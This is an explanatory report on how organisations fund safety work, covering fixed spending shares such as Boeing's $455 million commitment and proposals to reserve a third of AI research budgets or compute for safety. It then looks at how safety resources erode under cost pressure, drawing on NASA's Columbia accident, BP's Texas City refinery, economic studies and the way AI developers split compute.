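The comparison is misleading because the $87 million covers only compliance, while the $455 million can also go to quality and safety, which an aircraft manufacturer already spends money on. If Boeing had planned another $65 million a year of qualifying quality and safety work, it could have met the requirement without spending anything extra. The required yearly spending was also about 0.2 percent of Boeing's 2024 revenue.

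A judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024. According to Richer, in *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*, he objected that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the independent monitor. The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) then replaced the deal, with no guilty plea. It kept the $455 million but changed the arrangements around it:

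- **Period.** Spending counts from 24 July 2024, the date of the plea proposal, so Boeing already had ten months' worth when it signed. The obligation lasts until at least late May 2027, unless prosecutors end it early.
- **Checking.** Under the plea deal, the government would have chosen a monitor, who would have filed a public summary of each annual report with the court. Boeing now retains a compliance consultant, who also reports to the government, and must itself send prosecutors proof of its spending at least twice a year.
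- **What counts.** Boeing may count money it spends on carrying out the consultant's recommendations, but not the consultant's fees.

The clause that sets the sum does not state Boeing's earlier spending, so prosecutors can confirm that the company spent $455 million without learning how much of it was new. If Boeing falls short, they can extend the agreement by up to a year or treat the shortfall as a breach.

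In November 2025 the judge, Reed O'Connor, dismissed the criminal case at the government's request. He wrote that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to protect the flying public, but that he couldn't refuse the request merely because he disagreed with it. Lawyers for some of the victims' families had opposed the deal and called it "unprecedented", American Machinist reports. The magazine also repeats the government's figure of more than $1.1 billion for Boeing's total outlay. The $455 million that Boeing spends on its own programmes is about 40 percent of that.

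### A third of AI research budgets

The best-known fixed share in AI comes from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (2023), who called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024.

They expected problems such as detecting a model's false answers to need dedicated research, whereas a developer can make a model more capable by training it with more compute. They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. They thought that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

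None of this shows that a third is the right amount. The paper gives no calculation for this figure and describes it only as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If capability research took the other two thirds, it would get twice as much as safety, so the two are comparable only if much of the budget goes to something else. The figure is best read as a judgement that the existing share was far too small. Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*.

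Other researchers soon asked developers for the same minimum of one third, in an October 2023 statement included in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Their third covers only "AI safety", not ethical use, so they were asking for more safety research from the same budget. None of the AI laws and codes discussed above includes a fixed share.

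More recent proposals apply to compute instead of money. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wants the US government to slow the most advanced work. Its *How to pace the US frontier* would require developers to use perhaps 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The safety share would start at about 5 percent while auditors learned how to check it.

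The Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefers conditional reallocation to a permanent share. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, it proposes defining in advance which automated research would be dangerous, and encouraging companies to move compute and staff out of that research once they pass a threshold. This avoids taking resources from harmless work, but someone would have to notice the threshold in time, and safety teams would have to absorb a large increase in compute and staff at a critical moment.

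### Whether the share should stay constant

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to examine who should give up the compute and when. The imagined developer starts with 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on customers. Over 18 months, its AI systems progress from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if nothing changes, a figure taken from an AI Futures Project example.

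Raising safety's share of compute to a constant 14.8 percent, with the extra compute taken from customers, reduces the chance to 57.7 percent. A schedule that takes the same total from customers, but starts with more than a third of compute on safety and then lowers the share, reduces the chance to 51.0 percent. Early safety research does more good because what the company learns protects it for the rest of the period. The results depend on assumed values, so the percentages shouldn't guide policy, but the argument for doing more safety research early is plausible. It also suggests that starting at 5 percent and rising to 25, as the AI Futures Project proposes, has a drawback, which the project accepts in order to test the checks.

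Taking compute from capability research delays better models, which gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays the day when the company finishes and can turn its research chips over to customers. In the main version of the model, customers should give up the compute if they could use most of those chips straight away. Otherwise, capability research should contribute. The answer changes with the inputs. For example, if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute, it should contribute in either case.

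Gan also finds that a regulator setting a constant share does only a little worse for not knowing how well safety research works, but the harm is greater if that research also makes models more capable. In that case, the regulator's choice could leave the chance of catastrophe as much as 5.9 percentage points higher than a better-informed choice would, compared with 0.15 points without this side effect.

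### How organisations can meet the number and miss the purpose

The cheapest way to meet a spending rule is to relabel existing work. Suppose a developer has a research budget of $900 million and counts $90 million of it as safety, and a new rule requires a third. The developer also spends $120 million of that budget on training models to refuse harmful requests and $90 million on protecting them from theft. If it counts both as safety, it reaches $300 million without hiring anyone. This would not necessarily be dishonest, since both activities reduce risk. The list of research in Bengio and colleagues is broad enough to include work on honesty and reliability that a company would do anyway to please its customers.

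California limits relabelling by defining which staff count towards its nurse-to-patient ratios. A nurse manager counts only while caring for patients. Research is harder to classify, and the AI Futures Project expects most of it to mix safety and capability work. It therefore proposes that companies publish, with limited exceptions, the code and results of everything they do with the compute reserved for safety. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals. However, researchers might avoid testing safeguards on the company's newest models, because publication could reveal how those models work.

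A minimum can also become a maximum. Before the rule, a safety director might have won $350 million by explaining what the work required. Afterwards, the finance director can point out that the company complies with the law by spending $300 million. To address this, California requires hospitals to add nurses beyond the ratio when patients are sicker, based on each hospital's own assessment of their needs. The ratio still protects patients if that assessment is too low.

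A larger budget is of limited use if there is nobody qualified to hire. California introduced its nurse-to-patient ratios during a shortage of nurses, and hospitals found recruitment slow and expensive. A developer with 2 percent of its researchers working on safety would need more than 16 times as many safety researchers to raise that share to a third. It could move people from other teams, but they would need time to learn the work.

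Temporary workers may not be an adequate substitute for permanent staff. Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues (2022), in *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, compared daily rosters with deaths at three hospitals. An extra 12-hour shift by a registered nurse on the hospital's own staff was associated with 9.6 percent lower odds of a patient dying, but they found no such association for agency staff or support workers. A staffing ratio that counted every worker equally would have hidden this difference, though the hospitals all belonged to one organisation and the result may not hold elsewhere.

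### What the share is a share of

People can agree on a percentage but disagree about the amount if they apply it to different totals. For example, a developer might spend $5 billion a year on research and development, and $8 billion on compute for research and customers combined, up from $3 billion on compute a year ago.

| Rule | Amount for safety |
|---|---|
| A third of the research and development budget | $1.67 billion |
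| A quarter of all compute | $2 billion |
| A fifth of the compute it had a year ago | $0.6 billion |

The highest percentage doesn't produce the largest amount. The last row resembles OpenAI's promise, which covered 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 and so would not grow with later purchases. Anthropic's estimate for security staff is instead based on the number of employees.

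Companies can also change the base on which the share is calculated. If this developer reclassifies $1 billion of its model training as a cost of running products, its research budget falls to $4 billion and the required third to $1.33 billion. The safety team loses about $333 million, even though its share is still one third. A rule on compute is less exposed to accounting choices, but it leaves out salaries, so a team with thousands of chips and only four researchers could satisfy it.

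How strict a staffing ratio is can depend heavily on which nurses it counts. South Korean law requires two nurses for every five patients and California requires one, but the Korean ratio counts all the nurses a hospital employs, while California's counts only those on duty. A Korean hospital with 100 patients needs 40 nurses. If each works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, about 9.5 are on duty at any time, or one for every 10.5 patients.

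### The case for a crude number

Supporters can accept most of these criticisms and still prefer fixed amounts to a duty to provide "adequate" resources. TD Bank could call its flat budget adequate, but nobody at Byron could have claimed that a senior operator was present when the chair was empty. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that corruption is easier to catch when an official ignores a company's misuse of compute than when the official gives the company a generous risk assessment, because the assessment is a matter of opinion. The group still prefers risk limits if competent assessors can run them, since a fixed share of compute slows development by the same rule whether or not the work is dangerous.

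A numerical requirement helps only if someone checks it and acts when it isn't met. Only 63 percent of larger South Korean hospitals met the nurse requirement in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*, even though the standard was low. Inspectors could have found the other 37 percent by counting nurses and patients.

The hypothetical AI developer described earlier planned 400,000 chip-hours of testing but delivered only 150,000. Its managers might have argued for months about whether that was adequate. If the law had required at least 300,000, an auditor could have seen that the testing fell short and reported a breach before the model's release, even if the specialists still disagreed about whether 300,000 was enough.

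## How safety resources shrink under pressure to produce and save

Most organisations have no fixed minimum for safety work, so managers decide the amount again each year. An adequate amount can shrink even if nobody decides that safety matters less. Output targets, deadlines and cost limits put managers under production pressure, and each small saving may look harmless on its own. PG&E spent less on its pipelines than its rates allowed in the years before the San Bruno explosion, and TD Bank kept its compliance budget flat while its risks grew. Researchers have tried to explain why this happens and measure whether organisations under pressure become more dangerous.

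### Drift towards the limits of safe operation

The best-known explanation comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied industrial accidents. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. The organisation fails financially beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable to staff beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. People have considerable freedom within these limits and keep trying small variations in how they do a job, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules.

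Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from financial failure, and staff look for ways to do it with less effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary.

An organisation usually notices when it is close to financial failure or is overloading its staff, because its accounts show losses or its staff complain and leave. It is harder to see when operations are close to becoming unsafe, especially where there are several layers of protection. Rasmussen pointed out that a breach of one layer has no immediate, visible effect, so people may not notice it. He expected such defences to wear away over time wherever cost pressure dominates.

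Suppose a chemical tank has a level gauge, an alarm and an operator who checks it every hour. Each would miss an overfilled tank one time in ten, independently of the others, so all three would miss it one time in a thousand. The gauge breaks, and a manager postpones the repair because the alarm and the operator are still there. Another manager, who assumes the gauge works, ends the hourly checks to save staff. Only the alarm is left, so one overfilled tank in ten now goes unnoticed, a hundred times as many as before. The alarm still catches the other nine, so both managers may conclude that their savings were safe. The hypothetical AI developer that released a model before finishing its tests could draw the same conclusion if nothing went wrong, and its managers would find it easier to take the testers' chips next time.

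Rasmussen's main example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open in 1987 and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the disaster to many earlier decisions about the ship's stability, the loading of trucks and passengers, the design of the berths and the crew's working patterns. People in separate departments made these decisions at different times, mostly to save money or time, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. He thought that if the final mistake had been prevented, a different one would probably have caused the accident later.

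Money spent on a wider safety margin may not keep it wide, because people adapt to it, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Safety campaigns counteract this, but only while someone keeps them going. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let staff practise working near it. A company could do part of this by listing overdue repairs beside the monthly costs, so that a manager who postponed a repair would see the backlog grow.

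Rasmussen drew his account largely from accident investigations and his own field studies. He did not measure how often organisations drift, or compare those that had accidents with others under the same pressure that had none. Investigators could probably find a history of small savings at almost any company. The model explains how normal decisions can add up to a disaster, but a manager can't use it to predict when one will happen or calculate how much money would prevent it.

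### The capability trap

Drift is hard to detect when nobody measures the right thing, but managers can also be misled by a measure they watch closely. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, management researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained why in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001). They start from the fact that staff have to divide limited time between producing things today and the upkeep, training and better methods that let them produce more later.

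When output falls short, a manager can tell staff to work harder or invest in making the work easier. Working harder usually means postponing maintenance and training, which raises output within days. Investing takes people away from production, so output falls before it improves. Most managers under pressure choose the faster option. The equipment and skills then deteriorate and output falls again, which adds pressure to postpone more maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

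*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, a companion paper by Repenning and Sterman, shows how managers can misread the results. It examines one firm's attempts to improve two core business processes. Success depended heavily on how managers explained poor performance and on the delay between investing in an improvement and seeing the reward. A manager who blames lazy staff, pressures them and sees output rise will feel vindicated. But the pressured staff have skipped maintenance, and the damage appears months later, when it looks like more laziness.

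A simplified version with invented numbers shows the timing. Let C be a plant's capability, where 1 means well maintained, m the share of effort that goes to upkeep, and t the time in years.

dC/dt = 0.1 × (m ÷ 0.2 − C)

output = C × (1 − m)

According to the first equation, capability moves towards the level that the upkeep can support, closing about a tenth of the gap each year. With 20 percent of effort on upkeep, C stays at 1 and output is 0.80. Management then cuts upkeep to 10 percent. The plant is as good as it was the day before and has more people producing, so output jumps to 0.90. From then on:

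C = 0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−0.1t)

output = 0.45 + 0.45 × e^(−0.1t)

| Years after the cut | Capability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Output stays above its old level for about two and a half years, so the cut would look like a success at two annual budget reviews. By the time output is back to 0.80, capability has fallen by 11 percent. For a little over five years, total production since the cut stays ahead of what the old policy would have delivered. A manager who changes jobs after four years therefore leaves with a good record, and her successor takes over a worn plant.

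The successor also has a strong reason not to reverse the cut if she is judged on this year's output. If she returns upkeep to 20 percent after five years, output immediately drops from 0.72 to 0.64. It takes about two more years to overtake what the plant would have produced if she had kept the cut in place.

The trap depends on wear being slow compared with the time between reviews. If capability changed ten times faster, the gain would last only three months and the first annual review would reveal the mistake. The equations are also too simple to guide a real budget. Taken literally, they imply that the plant would maximise long-run output by devoting half its effort to upkeep, which would be absurd for most factories. They also leave out accidents. At a plant where "capability" includes working alarms and trained operators, danger could rise well before output falls.

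Not every cut leads into the trap. If the plant had only ever needed 10 percent of its effort for upkeep, the higher output would have been permanent. For the first year or two, the accounts would look much the same either way. Managers who have already made one harmless cut may reasonably expect the next to be harmless too.

### The Space Shuttle in the 1990s

NASA, the US space agency, made a series of such cuts before it lost the Space Shuttle *Columbia* and seven astronauts on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch, and hot air entered the damaged wing on the way back. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) follows the Shuttle's money and staff through the previous decade:

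| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request | $4.13 billion (1993) | $3.21 billion (2003) | Down 22 percent, or about 40 percent after inflation |
| All workers | 30,091 (1993) | 17,462 (2002) | Down 42 percent |
| NASA's own staff | 3,781 (1993) | 1,718 (2002) | Down 55 percent |
| Budget for upgrades | $455 million (1994) | $175 million (1999) | Down 61 percent, then a partial recovery |

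NASA's whole budget lost only 13 percent of its purchasing power in that decade. The Shuttle lost far more because it shared a budget with the International Space Station, which kept costing more than planned. In 1994 the White House budget office insisted that NASA cover the station's overruns from its human space flight money, and the Shuttle was the only other large programme funded from it. In 1997, for example, Congress approved $3.15 billion for the Shuttle, and NASA moved $190 million of it, or 6 percent, to the station.

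The first cuts may well have been harmless. NASA reduced the Shuttle's operating costs by 21 percent between 1991 and 1994, and the National Academy of Public Administration attributed the savings mainly to greater efficiency. But NASA needed further savings, and an internal review concluded that it could remove another 5,900 people without compromising safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put this cut at just under 13 percent of the workforce, but its own staffing table shows about 23 percent.

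Experts disagreed about these later cuts. A 1995 committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that needed much less supervision from NASA. It recommended a smaller safety organisation "without reducing safety". NASA's independent safety panel replied that calling the Shuttle mature showed a complacency that could lead to serious mishaps. José Garcia, a senior engineer at the launch site, wrote to President Clinton about plans to stop government and contractor teams checking each other's work. He admitted that the double checking was expensive but considered it the most important reason for the Shuttle's success.

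By early 2000 NASA's leaders accepted that they had cut too deeply. Studies had found that the core staff was overworked, and some important technical areas depended on a single person. NASA stopped the reductions and decided to hire several hundred people.

Money for equipment was harder to restore. NASA planned to spend $1.84 billion on upgrades over five years, then cut the plan by a third a year later, mainly because the ageing Shuttle had become more expensive to run. This resembles the capability trap, since running old equipment used up money meant for improving it. NASA also asked for $600 million to repair its buildings and received nothing. It had put up nets in the Shuttle's assembly hall to protect the spacecraft from concrete falling from the ceiling.

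The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's budget an indirect role in the accident. It described a "silent safety" system that budget cuts had left without enough resources, staff, independence or authority. This made safety staff less able to challenge managers, who were under intense pressure to finish a section of the space station by a fixed date. The board traced the roots of the accident "in part" to the political environment of the 1990s and considered NASA's culture as important as the foam. It did not claim that a larger budget would have saved the crew. A month before the board's report was published, Pianin (2003), in *Panelist Faults NASA Cutbacks*, reported that the board had found no evidence that the cuts led directly to the disaster.

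The Shuttle's history is a reason for caution even with the indirect claim. Investigators of the 1986 *Challenger* accident had already found an ineffective safety organisation and schedule pressure before the cuts of the 1990s, so the same failings had appeared under a different budget. However, they also reported a shortage of spare parts and a flight rate too high for the available resources. A budget can become inadequate without being cut if the work grows.

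### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers were restarting a unit after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overfilled, and the liquid escaped through a tall stack that had no flare to burn it safely. It formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited.

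The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or CSB, published its report in March 2007. Much of its evidence on spending came from BP itself. In 2002 the refinery's new director had found the equipment "in complete decline", and a senior executive asked how it had got into such a state. BP's internal analysis compared spending over the previous decade, first under the oil company Amoco and then under BP, which merged with Amoco in 1999:

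- Capital spending fell by 84 percent from 1992 to 2000.
- Total maintenance spending fell by 41 percent from 1992 to 1999.
- Capital spending on safe operation, health and the environment fell by 78 percent from 1992 to 2002.

The analysis concluded that the Texas City refinery's problems were "clearly linked" to lower maintenance spending. In 1999 BP's head office had ordered its refineries to cut their fixed cash costs by 25 percent. One refinery manager considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. Its savings included cuts to inspection staff, fire drills and training. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight.

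After the 2002 warning, maintenance costs rose by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, but a significant part of the increase paid for unplanned shutdowns and mechanical failures. An industry comparison showed Texas City spending more on maintenance than similar refineries, so managers set a goal of cutting it by 25 percent. Yet the refinery ranked 79th out of 82 in the country for the proportion of time its equipment was available. A plant in the capability trap can easily look wasteful because emergency repairs cost more than the routine work that would have prevented them.

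BP's bonuses also drew attention away from process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. In the refinery's bonus plan, cost measures counted for 50 percent and safety for 10 percent. The only safety measure was the rate of personal injuries, which didn't include a leak of flammable gas that hurt nobody. After 2003 the bonus formula no longer included a measure of how promptly the refinery completed process safety work. The proportion of that work done on time fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. Leaks and other releases rose from 399 to 607 a year over the same period, even though managers reported the refinery's best ever injury rate in July 2004.

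In 2004 the refinery made a profit of more than $1 billion, the most of any BP refinery, so a lack of money doesn't explain the cuts. Late that year head office asked for another 25 percent budget cut, and the refinery's manager got less than half of the money restored. On 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, the refinery's own safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

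The CSB made a stronger causal claim than the Columbia board. It found that cost-cutting, a failure to invest and production pressure from BP's executives had "impaired process safety performance", leaving the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. It could also connect low spending to details of the accident. Managers knew before the restart that the tower's level indicator, a sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but the refinery had not repaired them. Three years earlier, BP's engineers had proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. The operators were probably exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

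BP disagreed. In EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), a company spokesman said that BP's own accident investigation had not identified funding or budget decisions as root causes. That is hard to reconcile with the company's 2002 analysis, at least regarding the condition of the equipment. But BP could fairly argue that money was not the only problem. The stack had lacked a flare since the 1950s, long before the cuts. Supervision was poor during the restart, and BP had placed temporary offices, where most of the victims were working, much too close to the unit. Moving those offices would have cost little compared with the repairs and would have saved most or all of the 15 lives.

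The two investigations are also not fully independent of each other. According to its summary on Spaceflight Now, the Columbia board decided early on that the accident was probably rooted to some degree in NASA's history and culture, and widened its inquiry to cover budgets. The CSB then deliberately copied this approach. Both teams were therefore looking for organisational causes, so it isn't surprising that they found them. The spending figures and the ignored warnings are still well documented.

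### What the statistics show

Investigators start with a disaster and work backwards, so they can't tell how many organisations made similar cuts and had no accident. Economists have instead compared many companies, most of which never had a disaster.

Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She needed three decades of records because accidents are so rare. After allowing for other differences between airlines, she found that lower profits were followed by higher rates of accidents and lesser incidents, especially among the smaller airlines. This fits the idea that an airline short of money spends less on maintenance or training, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because bad management could cause both low profits and accidents.

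In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw matched injury records from individual US workplaces with the finances of the companies that owned them. Injury rates rose with a company's debt. To separate the effect of money from that of management, they also looked at events that suddenly gave companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. Injuries increased when cash fell and decreased when it rose, which is good evidence that a lack of money itself makes workplaces more dangerous.

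Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less. If the injuries caused even part of that difference, cutting safety spending was bad for shareholders as well as workers. A company might still make the cuts because it needs the savings this quarter to pay a lender, while the injuries and their costs come later.

Companies can feel this pressure without being short of cash. Financial analysts publish forecasts of company profits, and share prices often fall when a company misses the forecast. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, identified companies that only just met or beat their forecasts, since many of these had probably made a last effort to get there. They compared injury records from these companies' workplaces with records from companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably.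 About one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness in a year at the companies that only just succeeded, compared with one in 27 at the others:

(1 ÷ 24) ÷ (1 ÷ 27) = 1.125, so the rate was about 12 percent higher

The companies that narrowly met their forecasts had also increased their employees' workloads and made unusual cuts in optional spending, which may explain the injuries. These companies might differ from others in ways the study could not observe. But if the cause were poor management, the companies that missed their forecasts would probably have had even more injuries, and they had fewer.

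In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, by contrast, Catherine Hausman (2014) found that safety did not get worse on any measure she examined, and improved on some, after US utilities sold nuclear reactors to new owners. Around 2000, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned their money by selling power at market prices. Some people feared that these companies would neglect safety. Hausman compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales, so that industry-wide improvements would not distort the result. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, enforcement by the regulator and workers' radiation exposure.

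### Why the nuclear result was different

The most likely explanation is that an unsafe reactor quickly stops earning money. Take a reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts and sells its power at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour:

1,000 × 24 × $40 = $960,000 a day

A two-week shutdown after a fault would cost the owner of a deregulated nuclear reactor about $13 million in sales. A regulated utility could often recover much of its cost from customers whether or not the reactor ran, so owners of deregulated reactors had more reason to prevent faults. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, 2012) found that reactors' operating performance improved by about 10 percent with deregulation and the concentration of ownership, mostly because outages became shorter and less frequent. In that situation, profit and safety require some of the same maintenance.

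A company can want profit without being short of money. Rose studied airlines with poor financial results, and Cohn and Wardlaw studied companies with debts or a sudden loss of cash, whereas the companies in Hausman's study could afford to buy nuclear reactors. The difference between the studies may therefore depend less on who owns a hazardous plant than on whether the owner can pay for work that takes years to bring a return.

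But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Texas City refinery was highly profitable and lost money when equipment broke down. Process safety failures cost it $136 million in the first part of 2004 alone. Its managers still looked for cuts, partly because their bonuses depended heavily on costs. The losses were small beside $1 billion in profit, and head office saw the refinery as expensive rather than neglected. Losses from breakdowns encourage people to maintain equipment only if they can connect those breakdowns to missing maintenance.

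Outside inspection probably made a difference too. The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every US nuclear plant and can order a reactor to shut down. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, had visited Texas City mainly after deaths, and CSB found that it carried out very few full process safety inspections anywhere. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between profit forecasts and injuries where unions had a larger presence, where insurance premiums responded more to injury claims and where companies did more business with the government. This supports the explanation, because in each case somebody outside management could make injuries expensive for the company.

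The studies also measured different things. An injury rate mostly records common accidents, such as falls and strained backs. At the Texas City refinery, it improved while the danger of an explosion grew, so the refinery would have looked like a success in a 2004 study based on injury rates. Hausman's measures are closer to the risk that matters at a nuclear plant, because an unplanned shutdown or a fire can be an early step towards a serious accident. But no US reactor melted down during the period, under either type of owner, so her data can't show whether the chance of a meltdown changed from, say, one in 10,000 a year to one in 5,000.

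Time could also account for some of the difference. The sales began in 1999, so Hausman could follow the new owners for little more than a decade at most, and for less time after later sales. In its own analysis, BP traced the condition of Texas City to cuts that started 13 years before the explosion. Good management would be expected to improve output in the first years after a change of owner, but the capability trap also improves output at first. Good management is the more plausible explanation because several safety measures improved, and a plant that postponed its maintenance should eventually have had more faults.

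Someone watching a single organisation needs measures that change before output does. At Texas City, leaks had increased by half and known faults went unrepaired. At NASA, upgrades were late and some specialists had no replacement. These signs were visible years before the accidents, and people in both organisations reported them to the executives who set the budgets. Restoring the resources would have raised costs immediately, while the benefit would have been avoiding an accident, and as Repenning and Sterman's title puts it, nobody ever gets credit for that.

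## How AI developers divide compute and staff, and how much goes to safety

Investigators could trace the cuts at NASA and Texas City because both organisations had recorded their yearly spending on staff, upgrades and maintenance. Outsiders have no comparable records for AI developers. The companies release some compute totals, and researchers have estimated parts of the rest, but very few of these figures separate safety from other work.

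### What developers use compute for

AI developers use compute to test ideas in experiments, train the models they will release, run finished models for customers (called inference), and run models for their own staff. The final training run produces a named model, such as GPT-4.5. Most research spending goes to work other than final training runs, although people often treat the cost of the final run as the cost of the model.

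*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives figures for three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which $480 million (9.6 percent) went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data (material that models generate for training) and unreleased models.

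Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 percent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 percent of $216 million at Z.ai. The companies did not publish the cost of the runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the number of operations each run needed:

cost = operations ÷ (a chip's maximum operations per hour × proportion of the maximum achieved) × price per chip-hour

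For example, suppose a model needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations on chips that can each perform at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ an hour, at $2 per chip-hour. If the chips achieve 25 percent of their maximum, the run takes about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $6.7 million. At 15 percent it costs $11.2 million, and at 35 percent $4.8 million. Outsiders rarely know the true percentage, so the estimates have wide margins of error. Even so, final runs would make up most of MiniMax's research compute only if the true figure were more than double the estimate, and the estimates for OpenAI and Z.ai would have to be even further off.

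Based on OpenAI's 2024 figures, a promise to spend 5 percent of compute on safety would have been worth $24 million if it covered only final training runs and $250 million if it covered all research compute.

The amount of compute that goes to serving customers (inference) depends on how many a company has. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Z.ai earned only $27 million in the first half of 2025 and spent about 20 times as much on research compute as on inference.

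Internal use is growing quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October finding that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. This growth makes the compute categories harder to separate, because when an agent writes code for a new safety test, the company could record the compute as research, internal use or safety.

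### How much compute they have

Epoch estimated how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025, counted in the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip:

| Developer | Best estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
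| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The range for OpenAI is fairly narrow because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use, and their ranges are wide because outsiders don't know what share the laboratories get.

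Earlier totals for compute spending are already out of date. OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, and OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

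With growth this fast, a safety team can receive much more compute every year and still have a shrinking share of the total. If a team starts with 6 percent of the company's compute, and its allocation doubles in a year while the company's total quadruples, its share falls to 3 percent. The fall might be harmless if the team has everything it needs, since the compute needed to test a model doesn't necessarily rise in line with the compute needed to serve more customers. But if the extra compute goes into making models more capable, the safety team may also have more to study.

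### Who decides, and what happens in a shortage

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent chips from cloud companies, often under multi-year contracts, so their executives choose the total capacity long before they know what each team will need. About 80 percent of Anthropic's future commitments cannot be cancelled or require payment even if the company doesn't use the capacity, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which describes a draft prospectus seen by Reuters. Once Anthropic is committed to paying for chips, letting a safety team use idle ones costs almost nothing extra, but few chips are idle during a shortage.

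Unlike independent AI developers, Google DeepMind shares compute with the rest of Google. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes running Gemini models for business customers. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendation systems. The compute available to its safety researchers therefore depends on both how much Google gives DeepMind and how DeepMind divides it.

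Shareholders could in principle influence the division too. Anthropic's founders plan to keep 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters after the company goes public, and the company warned investors in its draft prospectus that this could lead to decisions against their financial interests. The founders could use their votes to give safety researchers chips that would earn more serving customers, though the arrangement doesn't require them to. Developers have published much less about who settles routine disputes between safety and product teams over the next week's chips.

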